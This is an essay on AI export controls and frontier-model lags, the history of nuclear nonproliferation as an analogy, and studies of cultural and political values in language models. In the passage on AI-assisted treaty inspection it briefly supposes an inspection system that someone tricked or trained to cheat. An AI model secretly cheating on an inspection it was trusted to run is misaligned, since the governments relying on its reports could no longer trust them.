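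Limits on access to a model keep outsiders from matching its abilities for a few months, which gives defenders some time but does little to entrench a lead. Limits on chips last for years, but they offer weak protection against criminals, who need to run only a few copies of a model. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for an older closed model. A small group can afford that, while a state that wants to automate its economy needs data centres. Chip controls also give some protection against misuse by slowing the training of later models, but they affect the balance of power between states more.

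### What the June order changed

The order on Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days, too short to affect any of these lags. Its effect on trust may last longer. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, describe several quick responses. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

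Graylin and Rosenwasser think none of this was coincidence, and they are probably right about the advertising. But no developer could train a model like GLM-5.2 in a day, or in the four days before 16 June, when CAISI says the weights came out. The order can explain how Z.ai presented the model and perhaps when it released it, but not why the model existed.

The same problem affects their figures from OpenRouter, a platform that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. The essay appeared on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order, so most of that rise must have come before the order. Low prices are a likely cause. The two percentages may also be shares of different totals, and they exclude large companies that buy directly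 from OpenAI or Anthropic. Isolating the order's effect would require comparing traffic in the months before and after June, preferably with separate figures for American and foreign customers.

Governments were also pursuing "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run without another state's permission, well before June. In 2025, the Biden administration's chip quotas had annoyed the allies it placed in its middle tier, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a Sovereign AI Index in April 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention that the United Arab Emirates has a national model built on Qwen, as Singapore does, but give no dates that would link either model to the order. The British consortium's plan for a fully sovereign model and the European Commission's infrastructure proposals also respond to concern about depending on another state. The order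 gave their supporters a better argument, but there is no good evidence yet of how much money or work it added.

Restricting access by nationality could also weaken the country that does it. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo that found more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, with an 80 per cent drop in 2025 alone. The order came after that decline, but another order like it would give foreign engineers a further reason to work elsewhere.

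Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denial may have sped up China's progress by forcing its companies to build cheaper models and then give them away. The timing fits their argument, since the gap in models narrowed during three years of chip controls. But nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their makers had been free to buy as many Nvidia chips as they wanted, and Somala and Bye's findings suggest the controls do hold back Chinese hardware. Beijing seems to be planning for the long term. When Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Chinese officials discouraged developers from buying it so that demand would go to domestic chips. This means accepting worse chips now, but it will make China harder to pressure later.

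### Which parts of AI a middle power can control

Woodward and Rogoyski treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and ask what it could realistically mean for a country such as Britain. A middle power can run trained models on computers it governs, and it can decide where it uses AI, what data the systems receive and what rules apply. It cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace, and it has little control over where its best researchers go.

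The cost of training explains much of this. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it grows two to three and a half times a year at the frontier, and two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier systems. If a government budgets for a model that would match today's best and the project takes three years, the leaders would, at that rate, be spending between 8 and 43 times as much on each model by the time it finished. A country can still train a useful model of its own, though serving national needs is a different aim from keeping up with the leaders every year. Mozilla describes how a public consortium in Switzerland trained such a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

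The proposed strategy combines several partial protections. Governments would negotiate guarantees of access, run important systems at home, keep open-weight models in reserve, pool computing power with neighbours, train specialists and maintain ordinary cyber defences. The open-weight reserve is better than many people assume, as the tests of Kimi K3 showed, but it depends on decisions in Beijing and Washington. China could stop its companies from releasing weights, for instance after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Excluded states would then have to switch from models about three months behind the frontier to American ones about six months behind, on Raschka's figures. Washington could restrict those too; according to Mozilla, it debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against one.

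Running a model domestically also requires chips, which most countries would have to buy from Nvidia under US export rules. Huawei is not an easy alternative because Chinese demand exceeds what it can make, and Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that it has postponed selling its AI chips worldwide. A state with its own data centre and a downloaded model could not lose service overnight the way Anthropic's customers did in June, but it might be unable to expand or replace its machines a few years later.

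### Encryption, satellite navigation and AI

In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption, which the rest of the world wanted, by classing it as a munition. Researchers published the methods, programmers shared free software, and companies lobbied against the rules. By 2000 the government had largely abandoned them. Woodward and Rogoyski see the same problem with open-weight models, which people can also copy at almost no cost.

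American control of satellite navigation lasted longer. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived its own system, GLONASS, together spending tens of billions of dollars. Europe built its own system despite decades of alliance with Washington, because it could not fully trust any promise of continued service. GPS was fully operational in 1995, but Galileo offered its first services only in 2016, and BeiDou did not cover the whole world until 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises about AI are even harder to believe, because the models belong to private companies that also answer to shareholders and creditors.

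Frontier AI resembles both encryption software and GPS. A model's weights are a file, like an encryption program, but an encryption program runs on any home computer. The weights of Kimi K3 alone take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which is the combined memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. Hosted AI is closer to GPS, because customers receive a service from expensive equipment that someone else owns and can switch off. Once a model's weights get out, everyone with a server or a rented account can get them within days. Building the capacity to run the model for a whole economy could take as long as launching satellites, unless other countries can buy the chips.

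### What would show a lead becoming permanent

Mozilla's figures imply that followers are improving faster than the leader, which would mean that the lag is shrinking rather than constant. The length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can currently handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, but if both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Such forecasts can be badly wrong, as Dborin's trend line shows.

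If AI took over much of the leader's research and cut the leader's doubling time to 3 months, while followers stayed at 3.9 months, the gap would stop closing and widen from 1.74 to about 3.3 times after a year. If the leader also kept its new models private, the public figures might not show this. In Davidson's scenario of three years' progress in four months, a four-month lead at the start could be worth about three years of progress at recent rates.

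Several measurements would help to tell a temporary lead from a lasting one:

- The lag on new, private tests, measured on the release day of each leading open model. An increase over several generations would mean more than one bad quarter.
- The time between a developer finishing a model internally and releasing it. Only the developer knows this now, so outsiders would need a legal right to the information or inspectors inside the company.
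- Each country's share of working AI chips, and whether China or anyone else can make advanced chipmaking machines. If Huawei were still four years behind in 2030 and falling further back, the balance between states would be hardening even if models stayed close.
- Whether followers reach some abilities first. If they only ever match what a leader has already shown, they may depend on its outputs or published ideas, and a stricter gate could leave them further behind.
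- How long customers in an excluded state need to move essential work to another model after losing access, and how much ability they lose in the process.

The fourth measurement could change how to interpret all the lags reported for 2026. Most closed models were on sale worldwide during the period those figures cover, so the lags measure how quickly others catch up when they can use the leader's products. If a state denied others access to all its frontier models for years, its lead might last much longer.

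## What nuclear nonproliferation locked in

No state has yet kept its best AI models from everyone else for years, so nobody can measure how long such a policy would preserve a lead. But governments have been trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons for eighty years. Their record is evidence of how well denial works against a determined state, and of which enforcement institutions last once officials have built them.

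### Secrecy before the bomb

Physicists imposed the first restrictions themselves. In February 1939, soon after German chemists had split the uranium atom, Leo Szilard of Columbia University began urging colleagues not to publish their results, so that Nazi Germany could not use them. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American secrecy rules, this first attempt failed largely because of poor communication with the leading French group. By June 1940, a committee of American scientists was reviewing papers on fission before publication.

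One unpublished paper showed that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. By withholding the paper, a few physicists without any legal power may have held back the German programme. But a Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had almost stopped publishing on the atomic nucleus, and concluded that the work had become secret. Secrecy probably also delayed the US project significantly, because the chairman of the government's uranium committee did not circulate an early British report that a bomb was feasible.

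### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a rare moment when influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its chief technical adviser, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own every uranium and thorium mine in the world, oversee all nuclear research and production plants, carry out inspections and license peaceful uses. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that the committee thought control of the mines would make secrecy unnecessary, because nobody could build a bomb without uranium, however much they knew.

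President Truman gave the proposal to Bernard Baruch to present at the United Nations. Baruch added sanctions for countries that broke the rules and removed the Security Council veto over those sanctions. The United States would start destroying its bombs only after the system was in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed disarmament first and controls afterwards, so each government was asking the other to take the first risk.

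The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* summarises documents from Stalin's archive on Soviet leaders' views of the offer. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov publicly condemned it as a device for keeping the American monopoly. In November Stalin approved a counter-offer of permanent international inspection within the Security Council system. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked them, and the plan was a "dead letter" by early 1947, according to the US Department of Energy's *International Control*.

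Zaidi and Dafoe judge that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. They also warn against drawing much from a single case. The two governments never tried shared control, so the failure does not show that shared control of a powerful technology can never work. The terms help explain the refusal, because a state that is behind has good reason to distrust an offer that lets the leader stay armed until everyone else has submitted to inspection. Oppenheimer thought the plan was "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

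The plan might have failed even with Soviet consent. By the 1950s prospectors had found far more uranium than anyone expected, so owning the mines would no longer have been a workable way to control it. The proposals for an AI equivalent of the IAEA or the NPT depend on a bottleneck in the supply of chips, which could also ease.

### The McMahon Act and Britain

Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, usually called the McMahon Act, while Baruch was still negotiating. The act made a civilian commission the owner of all fissile material in the country and nearly all the plants able to produce it. All data about making atomic weapons or fissile material became "restricted data" unless the commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if the jury recommended it.

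The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred American officials from sharing information with other countries, even about industrial uses of atomic energy, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also provided that any later international agreement would override the act. Its drafters thus treated the ban as a stopgap until something like the Baruch Plan came into force.

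The act made no exception for Britain, which had started the first concerted bomb programme, then transferred its expertise to the Manhattan Project and joined it as a junior partner. Britain had to build a bomb alone or do without one. According to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*, it exploded its first atomic device, of about 25 kilotons, off Australia on 3 October 1952, and its first successful hydrogen bomb, of 1.8 megatons, on 8 November 1957.

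Congress amended the McMahon Act in 1958, and the United States and Britain signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that July. President Eisenhower had long thought the Act was a mistake, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 helped persuade Congress to change it. The amendment allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own weapons. In practice only Britain qualified, so the amendment rewarded it for having built a bomb despite the American refusal to share. When weapons designers from the two countries met, the Americans were surprised by how much the British knew.

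The act also came too late to keep the main secrets from the Soviet Union. Spies at Los Alamos, including Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team, had passed on designs during the war. The ban therefore badly hurt Britain, a partner that wanted to cooperate openly, although Fuchs's exposure in 1950 gave Americans a real reason to doubt British security. The British government of 2026, which asked unsuccessfully for an exemption from the June order on Fable and Mythos, was in a similar but milder position, because it had lost a commercial service rather than a joint project.

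### A treaty with a cut-off date

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It divides its members by a single date, as the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* shows (UNODA is the UN's disarmament office). A "nuclear-weapon State" is one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, China by little more than two years. Every other country could join only as a non-nuclear state. The bargain between the two classes has four main parts:

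- Nuclear states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help a non-nuclear state make them.
- Non-nuclear states promise not to make or acquire the weapons, and let the IAEA inspect all their peaceful nuclear activities.
- All members keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those able to share equipment and knowledge undertake to do so.
- All members promise to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for this.

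The treaty's terms are hard to change. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of members, including every nuclear state and every member of the IAEA's governing board. Any of the five nuclear states can therefore block an amendment that would admit a sixth or set a date for disarmament. Leaving is easier, because a member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

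The treaty required its members to decide by majority, after 25 years, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The non-nuclear states thereby gave up a source of leverage, since they could no longer threaten to refuse the next renewal if the nuclear states failed to disarm.

The UN General Assembly had endorsed the treaty by a large majority in 1968. The vote list the IAEA printed with the text shows four countries against and 21 abstaining, including India, France, Brazil and Argentina. France and China did not join until 1992. India has never joined, because it objects to a treaty that lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else.

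### India's test and the suppliers

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. At the time, engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours, and one article of the NPT promises non-nuclear members the benefits of such explosions at low cost. India had not joined the treaty, so the test did not violate it. But India had produced the plutonium in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States.

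This was a failure of Atoms for Peace, the policy Eisenhower announced in 1953, under which the United States shared nuclear know-how with countries that promised not to build weapons. Summerscales names India and Pakistan among the countries that turned peaceful assistance to military use. The lesson for AI depends on the form of access. A reactor is much more like an open-weight model than like hosted access, because a country that buys a reactor has the machine and can extract plutonium from its fuel.

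After the Indian test, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what to sell and under what conditions. They later made most sales conditional on IAEA inspection of all the buyer's nuclear activities, which excluded India. In 2008, with strong American backing, the group exempted India from that condition. India regained access to civilian nuclear trade after 34 years, while keeping its weapons and staying outside the treaty. The group has given no such exemption to countries less important to American strategy.

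### How much the treaty prevented

In 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations. By the end of the 1970s there were six or seven, depending on whether India counts. There are now nine, and they held about 12,187 nuclear weapons at the start of 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *World nuclear forces* (2026).

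| State | First test | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Nuclear state |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1949 | Nuclear state |
| Britain | 1952 | Nuclear state |
| France | 1960 | Nuclear state, joined in 1992 |
| China | 1964 | Nuclear state, joined in 1992 |
| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced withdrawal in 2003 |
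| Israel | None acknowledged | Never joined |

The rate of spread is better evidence of the treaty's effect than the gap between 25 and nine, because Kennedy was describing a possible danger at a time when he wanted a ban on nuclear tests. Six states acquired the bomb from 1945 to 1967, or roughly one every four years, if Israel's first weapons date from about 1967, as historians usually estimate. In the 58 years since the treaty opened for signature, only India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have followed, or one every 14 or 15 years, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Meanwhile the number of countries with the skill and money to build a bomb grew, so technical difficulty alone cannot explain the slowdown.

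Scholars disagree about how much of this the treaty caused, mainly because states choose whether to join. Suppose that 20 countries could build a bomb but 15 don't want one. The 15 sign, and the other five refuse and build. Every signatory keeps its promise, but the treaty hasn't changed the number of nuclear states. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the treaty's effect from its members' prior preferences, and still found that members were less likely to seek the bomb.

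Other researchers give more of the credit to American power. Francis Gavin's *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) describes the treaty as one of many tools Washington used to keep both friends and enemies from acquiring nuclear weapons, along with security guarantees, sanctions and threats. In the 1970s, for example, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for defence, to stop their weapons work. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that sanctions rarely stopped a programme already under way but deterred other states from starting one, a success that is easy to miss because nothing visible happens.

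A third explanation is that few governments wanted the bomb. Jacques Hymans's *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) attributes the decision to build one to an unusual kind of nationalist leader. Brazil and Argentina fit both this view and the case for inspection. They had abstained in the 1968 vote on the treaty and run sensitive nuclear programmes for years, but under civilian governments they agreed to inspect each other before joining the treaty.

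These explanations partly depend on one another. An alliance lowers a country's demand for its own bomb, and inspection lowers it further by showing that a neighbour is not building one. The treaty probably helped prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but alongside protection and civilian trade, which made abstaining bearable. It also failed to stop some determined members, including Iraq and North Korea, from running secret programmes after they joined. Low demand is not permanent either. DW (2026), the German broadcaster, quotes SIPRI's Tytti Erasto as saying that nuclear policy in Finland and Sweden has changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the two countries joined NATO.

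The nuclear record therefore gives more support to a gate that offers excluded states something in return than to denial alone. The June order on Fable and Mythos offered allies neither protection nor an alternative service.

### A ranking of states and a habit of secrecy

The most durable result is the ranking of states. The five that had tested a nuclear weapon by the treaty's cut-off date are still the only recognised nuclear powers, and they are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The treaty's other members have had little success in holding them to their promise to disarm. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row, as Associated Press' *UN conference on nuclear non-proliferation fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports. The United States and Iran had argued over Iran's nuclear programme, but Chatham House's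 *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament.

The ranking may not last. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) quotes the conference's president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, calling the third failure "disastrous for this regime". Members nevertheless repeated their general support for the treaty, which has 191 parties. They can leave at three months' notice, so the arrangement falls far short of lock-in as Finnveden and colleagues define it, although it has lasted 58 years.

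Secrecy law has lasted even longer. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes the 1946 act and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes, up to the early 2000s, to set up a programme for restricting information. The current law, in U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*, still bars the exchange of restricted data with other nations until effective international safeguards exist, apart from authorised exceptions. Congress meant the ban to be temporary, but the safeguards that would end it have not been established in eighty years. Data also stay restricted by default until an official decides to release them. Habit helped sustain the controls, because after years of wartime secrecy many scientists found peacetime restrictions less objectionable than they would have before the war.

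Britain's privileged access has also become permanent. Parts of the 1958 agreement used to expire unless the two governments renewed them, which they had recently done every ten years. In 2024 they removed the expiry date to make the whole agreement "enduring", according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*.

Nuclear nonproliferation did not make any single ideology permanent. The recognised powers included two communist states and three democracies from the start. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it dissolved in 1991, but they did not keep the Communist Party in power. Russia inherited the Soviet Union's rank under the treaty, while Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons on their territory. The balance between states therefore outlasted the Soviet Union's values.

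This is only limited reassurance about AI, because nuclear weapons can deter foreign armies but cannot watch citizens, replace disloyal soldiers or preserve a founder's views. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI to do these things, which would remove causes of change that nuclear weapons left in place.

### The monopoly that lasted four years

The American monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The monopoly had not given the United States the decisive power that defenders and critics of gating both discuss, because the country had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and could not find and stop work deep inside Soviet territory. It also lacked the will to do so. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war to make Moscow accept international control, but Truman did not try it.

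Even a large lead may thus not last if its holder cannot or will not use it to stop the next country from catching up. The nuclear case is a weaker guide to a lead that grows by itself. AI systems already do part of the research on their successors, whereas owning atomic bombs did not help American physicists design better ones much faster.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear programmes are easier to detect than AI training. Zaidi and Dafoe note that a state can observe weapons tests and missile deployments without the other side's permission. Soviet leaders resisted foreign inspectors for decades, and Summerscales credits satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling with easing the deadlock. Training a model produces no explosion or fallout, but it does require chips, which have fewer suppliers for inspectors to monitor. Belfield counts between six and 59 manufacturers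 for each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain.

That advantage disappears if good models stop needing enormous data centres. Scher considers AI research harder to detect than past weapons programmes because it takes relatively few chips. He suggests watching people instead, and estimates that roughly tens of thousands matter. Inspectors could interview them, as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview staff. That treaty also lets members demand short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse, though no member has ever done so.

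AI's civilian value makes it harder to restrict than nuclear technology. In the 1940s nobody knew what atomic energy would be worth to the economy, and few places used it. Companies and governments around the world already use AI, so a country that loses access loses much more and has a stronger reason to build its own. That value also makes shared access a better inducement to accept restrictions than reactors were. Inspectors would have a harder task with AI. They can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a hospital and an attacker can use the same model weights.

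Ownership differs too. The US government had paid for the whole atomic programme, so Congress could place it under a public monopoly in 1946 with little resistance from investors. Private companies build frontier models and want to sell them abroad. They can lobby and sue against a gate, as one of Anthropic's customers did in June, which makes a permanent gate less likely. But a company may welcome restrictions that hold back its competitors, a motive the atomic commission did not have.

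The strategic value of nuclear weapons also reached a plateau. Britain's hydrogen bomb of 1957 was 72 times as powerful as its first device, but a better bomb adds little once a country can retaliate after any surprise attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau in the strategic value of AI. A country that matches today's best model may be far behind within two years, whereas matching the nuclear powers of 1967 provided a lasting deterrent, so a cut-off date would work badly for AI. Regulators would have to keep raising a computing-power threshold meant to cover only frontier models, and keep lowering one meant to contain a fixed ability, since that ability takes less computing power every year. Whoever set the threshold would therefore have continuing power over everyone else.

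The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be in enforcement, because an AI system could itself inspect code. Scher describes a system that would read a laboratory's programs and report only whether they broke the rules, so inspectors would never see the trade secrets. This could answer part of the old Soviet objection to foreign inspectors, but both sides would have to trust that the system examined everything and that nobody had tricked it or trained it to cheat.

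Leicht suggests that a leading state could also use such systems to watch for rivals without a treaty. But it would still need a way to close any data centre it found, and China has nuclear weapons to protect its data centres.

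## Whose values frontier models carry, and whether wider access makes them more plural

People ask language models how to treat their parents, what to think of a politician and whether a law is fair. A model's developer influences the answers by choosing the training data, the responses to reward and the principles to write down. A rule about access to a model therefore also affects whose values reach its users, unlike a rule about access to nuclear weapons, which carry no moral views.

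### Choosing values when people disagree

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates the technical problem of giving a system values from the question of which values to give it. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argues that even someone who discovered the true moral theory could not persuade everyone else by evidence and argument alone, because people hold different beliefs about how to live, many of them reasonable. The philosopher John Rawls called this the "fact of reasonable pluralism". Building one doctrine into AI would impose it on everyone who disagreed, and with a powerful technology that could become domination. Developers cannot avoid the choice by having a system learn from human behaviour, because they must still decide whose behaviour it learns from.

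Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles. One way is to find principles that people already accept for different reasons. For example, some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid harm, which leaves many questions open. Agreement among experts can also be narrower than it looks. A review of 84 codes of AI ethics found five shared principles, including transparency and privacy, but companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented.

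Another way is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Gabriel thinks they would probably demand safety, and might insist that AI benefit the worst-off people in the world. Someone who didn't know whether they would be American or Brazilian would be unlikely to accept limits on access based on nationality unless those limits also made the excluded people safer.

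The remaining option is to combine everyone's views, for example by voting. Like MacAskill, Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, whatever the method. Even a fair vote could lock in mistakes if nobody repeated it.

### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to represent or serve many sets of values instead of one. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three forms of it. Suppose a user asks whether adult children should take in their ageing parents:

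| Form | What the model does | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives every reasonable answer | It sets out the case for duty to parents, the case for independence and the case for professional care |
| Steerable | Answers faithfully from a requested perspective | Asked for a Confucian view, it says yes and explains filial duty |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | If 70 per cent of that population says yes, it says yes about 70 per cent of the time |

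The first form takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. It requires someone to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a bad decision can give a fringe claim the same weight as a well-supported one. A steerable model may reduce a culture to a stereotype. A distributional model needs a target population, which is hard to specify for a product sold worldwide. It also repeats harmful opinions as often as that population holds them.

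Standard training works against the distributional form. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the ones they prefer. If 60 of 100 raters prefer one answer, a model that simply maximises approval gives that answer every time and never reflects the other 40 raters' view. Sorensen and colleagues cite their own experiments and other research suggesting that such training reduces distributional pluralism. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that developers want a consistent product that is easy to scale, which favours a single pattern of answers unless an institution commits itself to preserving several.

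Overton pluralism fits existing products more easily. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) relays the view that long answers often already include a few perspectives. Earlier researchers combined a general model with several others, each representing one community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to present several perspectives on its own.

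### Living with permanent disagreement

A model can report many views while its developer still hopes that people will eventually agree. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them Google DeepMind researchers writing in a personal capacity, reject that hope as a basis for AI safety. They think many alignment researchers assume that rational people with enough time and information would converge on one ethics. Leibo and colleagues would instead plan for permanent disagreement. In their account, societies hold together through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, which work even when people's deepest beliefs conflict.

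They recommend that AI systems receive much more information about the context they operate in, and that developers keep adapting them to changing norms. Communities should be able to shape the systems they use, and many overlapping authorities should share decisions about acceptable behaviour. A single assistant for the whole world has to be bland enough to avoid offending even the most easily offended user. An offensive joke may suit a comedy writer's assistant but not a technical support line, so no single setting suits both.

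This view weakens the case for a guardian state that holds power while humanity deliberates. If people never converge, the deliberation has no natural end, and the guardian could always find a reason to wait. Leibo and colleagues think the main danger is that one person, system or coalition gathers overwhelming power. National gating that leaves the strongest AI with one holder increases that danger.

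Community control can let a community oppress its own members. A dissident gains little if the government chooses the settings on everyone's assistant. Leibo and colleagues would keep customisation within broader social limits, but somebody has to set those limits. Gabriel argues that governing a territory does not give anyone the right to decide how people use AI there.

### Whose answers the models resemble

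Researchers usually measure a model's values by giving it surveys that people have already answered. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) tested five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024 on ten questions from international values surveys, about subjects such as religion, abortion and trust in other people. Social scientists use the answers to these questions to place countries on a map with two axes. One runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity. The other runs from traditional to secular values. On this map, all five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

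Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as an average person from each of 107 countries and territories. This "cultural prompting" cut GPT-4o's average distance from the real answers from 2.42 to 1.57. Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Prompting brought the answers closer for 71 to 81 per cent of countries, depending on the model. OpenAI's models were therefore partly steerable, but users had to know to prompt them this way.

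*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the test with twelve models, including several Chinese ones and one built for Arabic speakers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten fell in the self-expression half, so the Western lean is not limited to OpenAI's models.

The models' precise positions are much less reliable. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much the answer varied with random chance and with the wording of the prompt. They added the two and divided by the spread between different models' average answers. The result was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42 per cent), meaning that the noise was larger than the differences between models. A change of tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units, as far as some countries are from each other. By Nguyen and Ahmad's coordinates, GPT-4o is about 3.1 units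 from the smaller GPT-4o mini, but only about 0.8 from a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Most of the twelve models were small, so these results are weak evidence about frontier models.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used a different survey to test eight larger models, including GPT-5 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most gave answers closest to American culture when the prompt named no country. Seven of the eight shifted their answers towards a particular country's culture when asked to, but they had trouble matching Japan and China.

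### Whether Chinese models carry different values

If a gate pushes excluded countries towards Chinese models, its effect on pluralism depends on how much those models differ from American ones. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two moral questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models, 20 times in each condition, and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. Every model answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On one questionnaire, the models' similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese people by about 0.30 on average, on a scale whose maximum is 1. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models than for the American ones. Asking in Chinese or giving the model a Chinese identity brought the answers only slightly closer to those of Chinese people.

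That questionnaire asked whether 19 actions, such as divorce and euthanasia, can be justified. It left out political systems, on which the survey had no Chinese answers. Models from the two countries differ most clearly on politics. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourable its own description was. This comes closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, because the first request did not reveal that anyone was testing opinions. American models working in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably. The figures that Chinese models working in Chinese described more favourably were mostly Chinese, Soviet, Russian and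 North Korean leaders. Language and country of origin each made a difference, so this comparison shows their combined effect.

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) describes a similar pattern. DeepSeek's ratings differed most from those of Western models on Mandarin scenarios about institutional issues such as official corruption, probably because of content moderation. A model may thus learn its everyday morality from text that developers everywhere use, and its political limits from its developer and government.

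This explanation does not fit every result. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen matched Chinese cultural values closely, while DeepSeek was nearer to American models on some measures. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), Chinese and American models differed, but often in the opposite direction from Chinese and American people. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) summarises two conflicting results on geopolitics. In one, even Chinese and Russian models favoured Western accounts; in the other, American and Chinese models each favoured their own country. The choice of model, language and topic can evidently reverse a study's finding.

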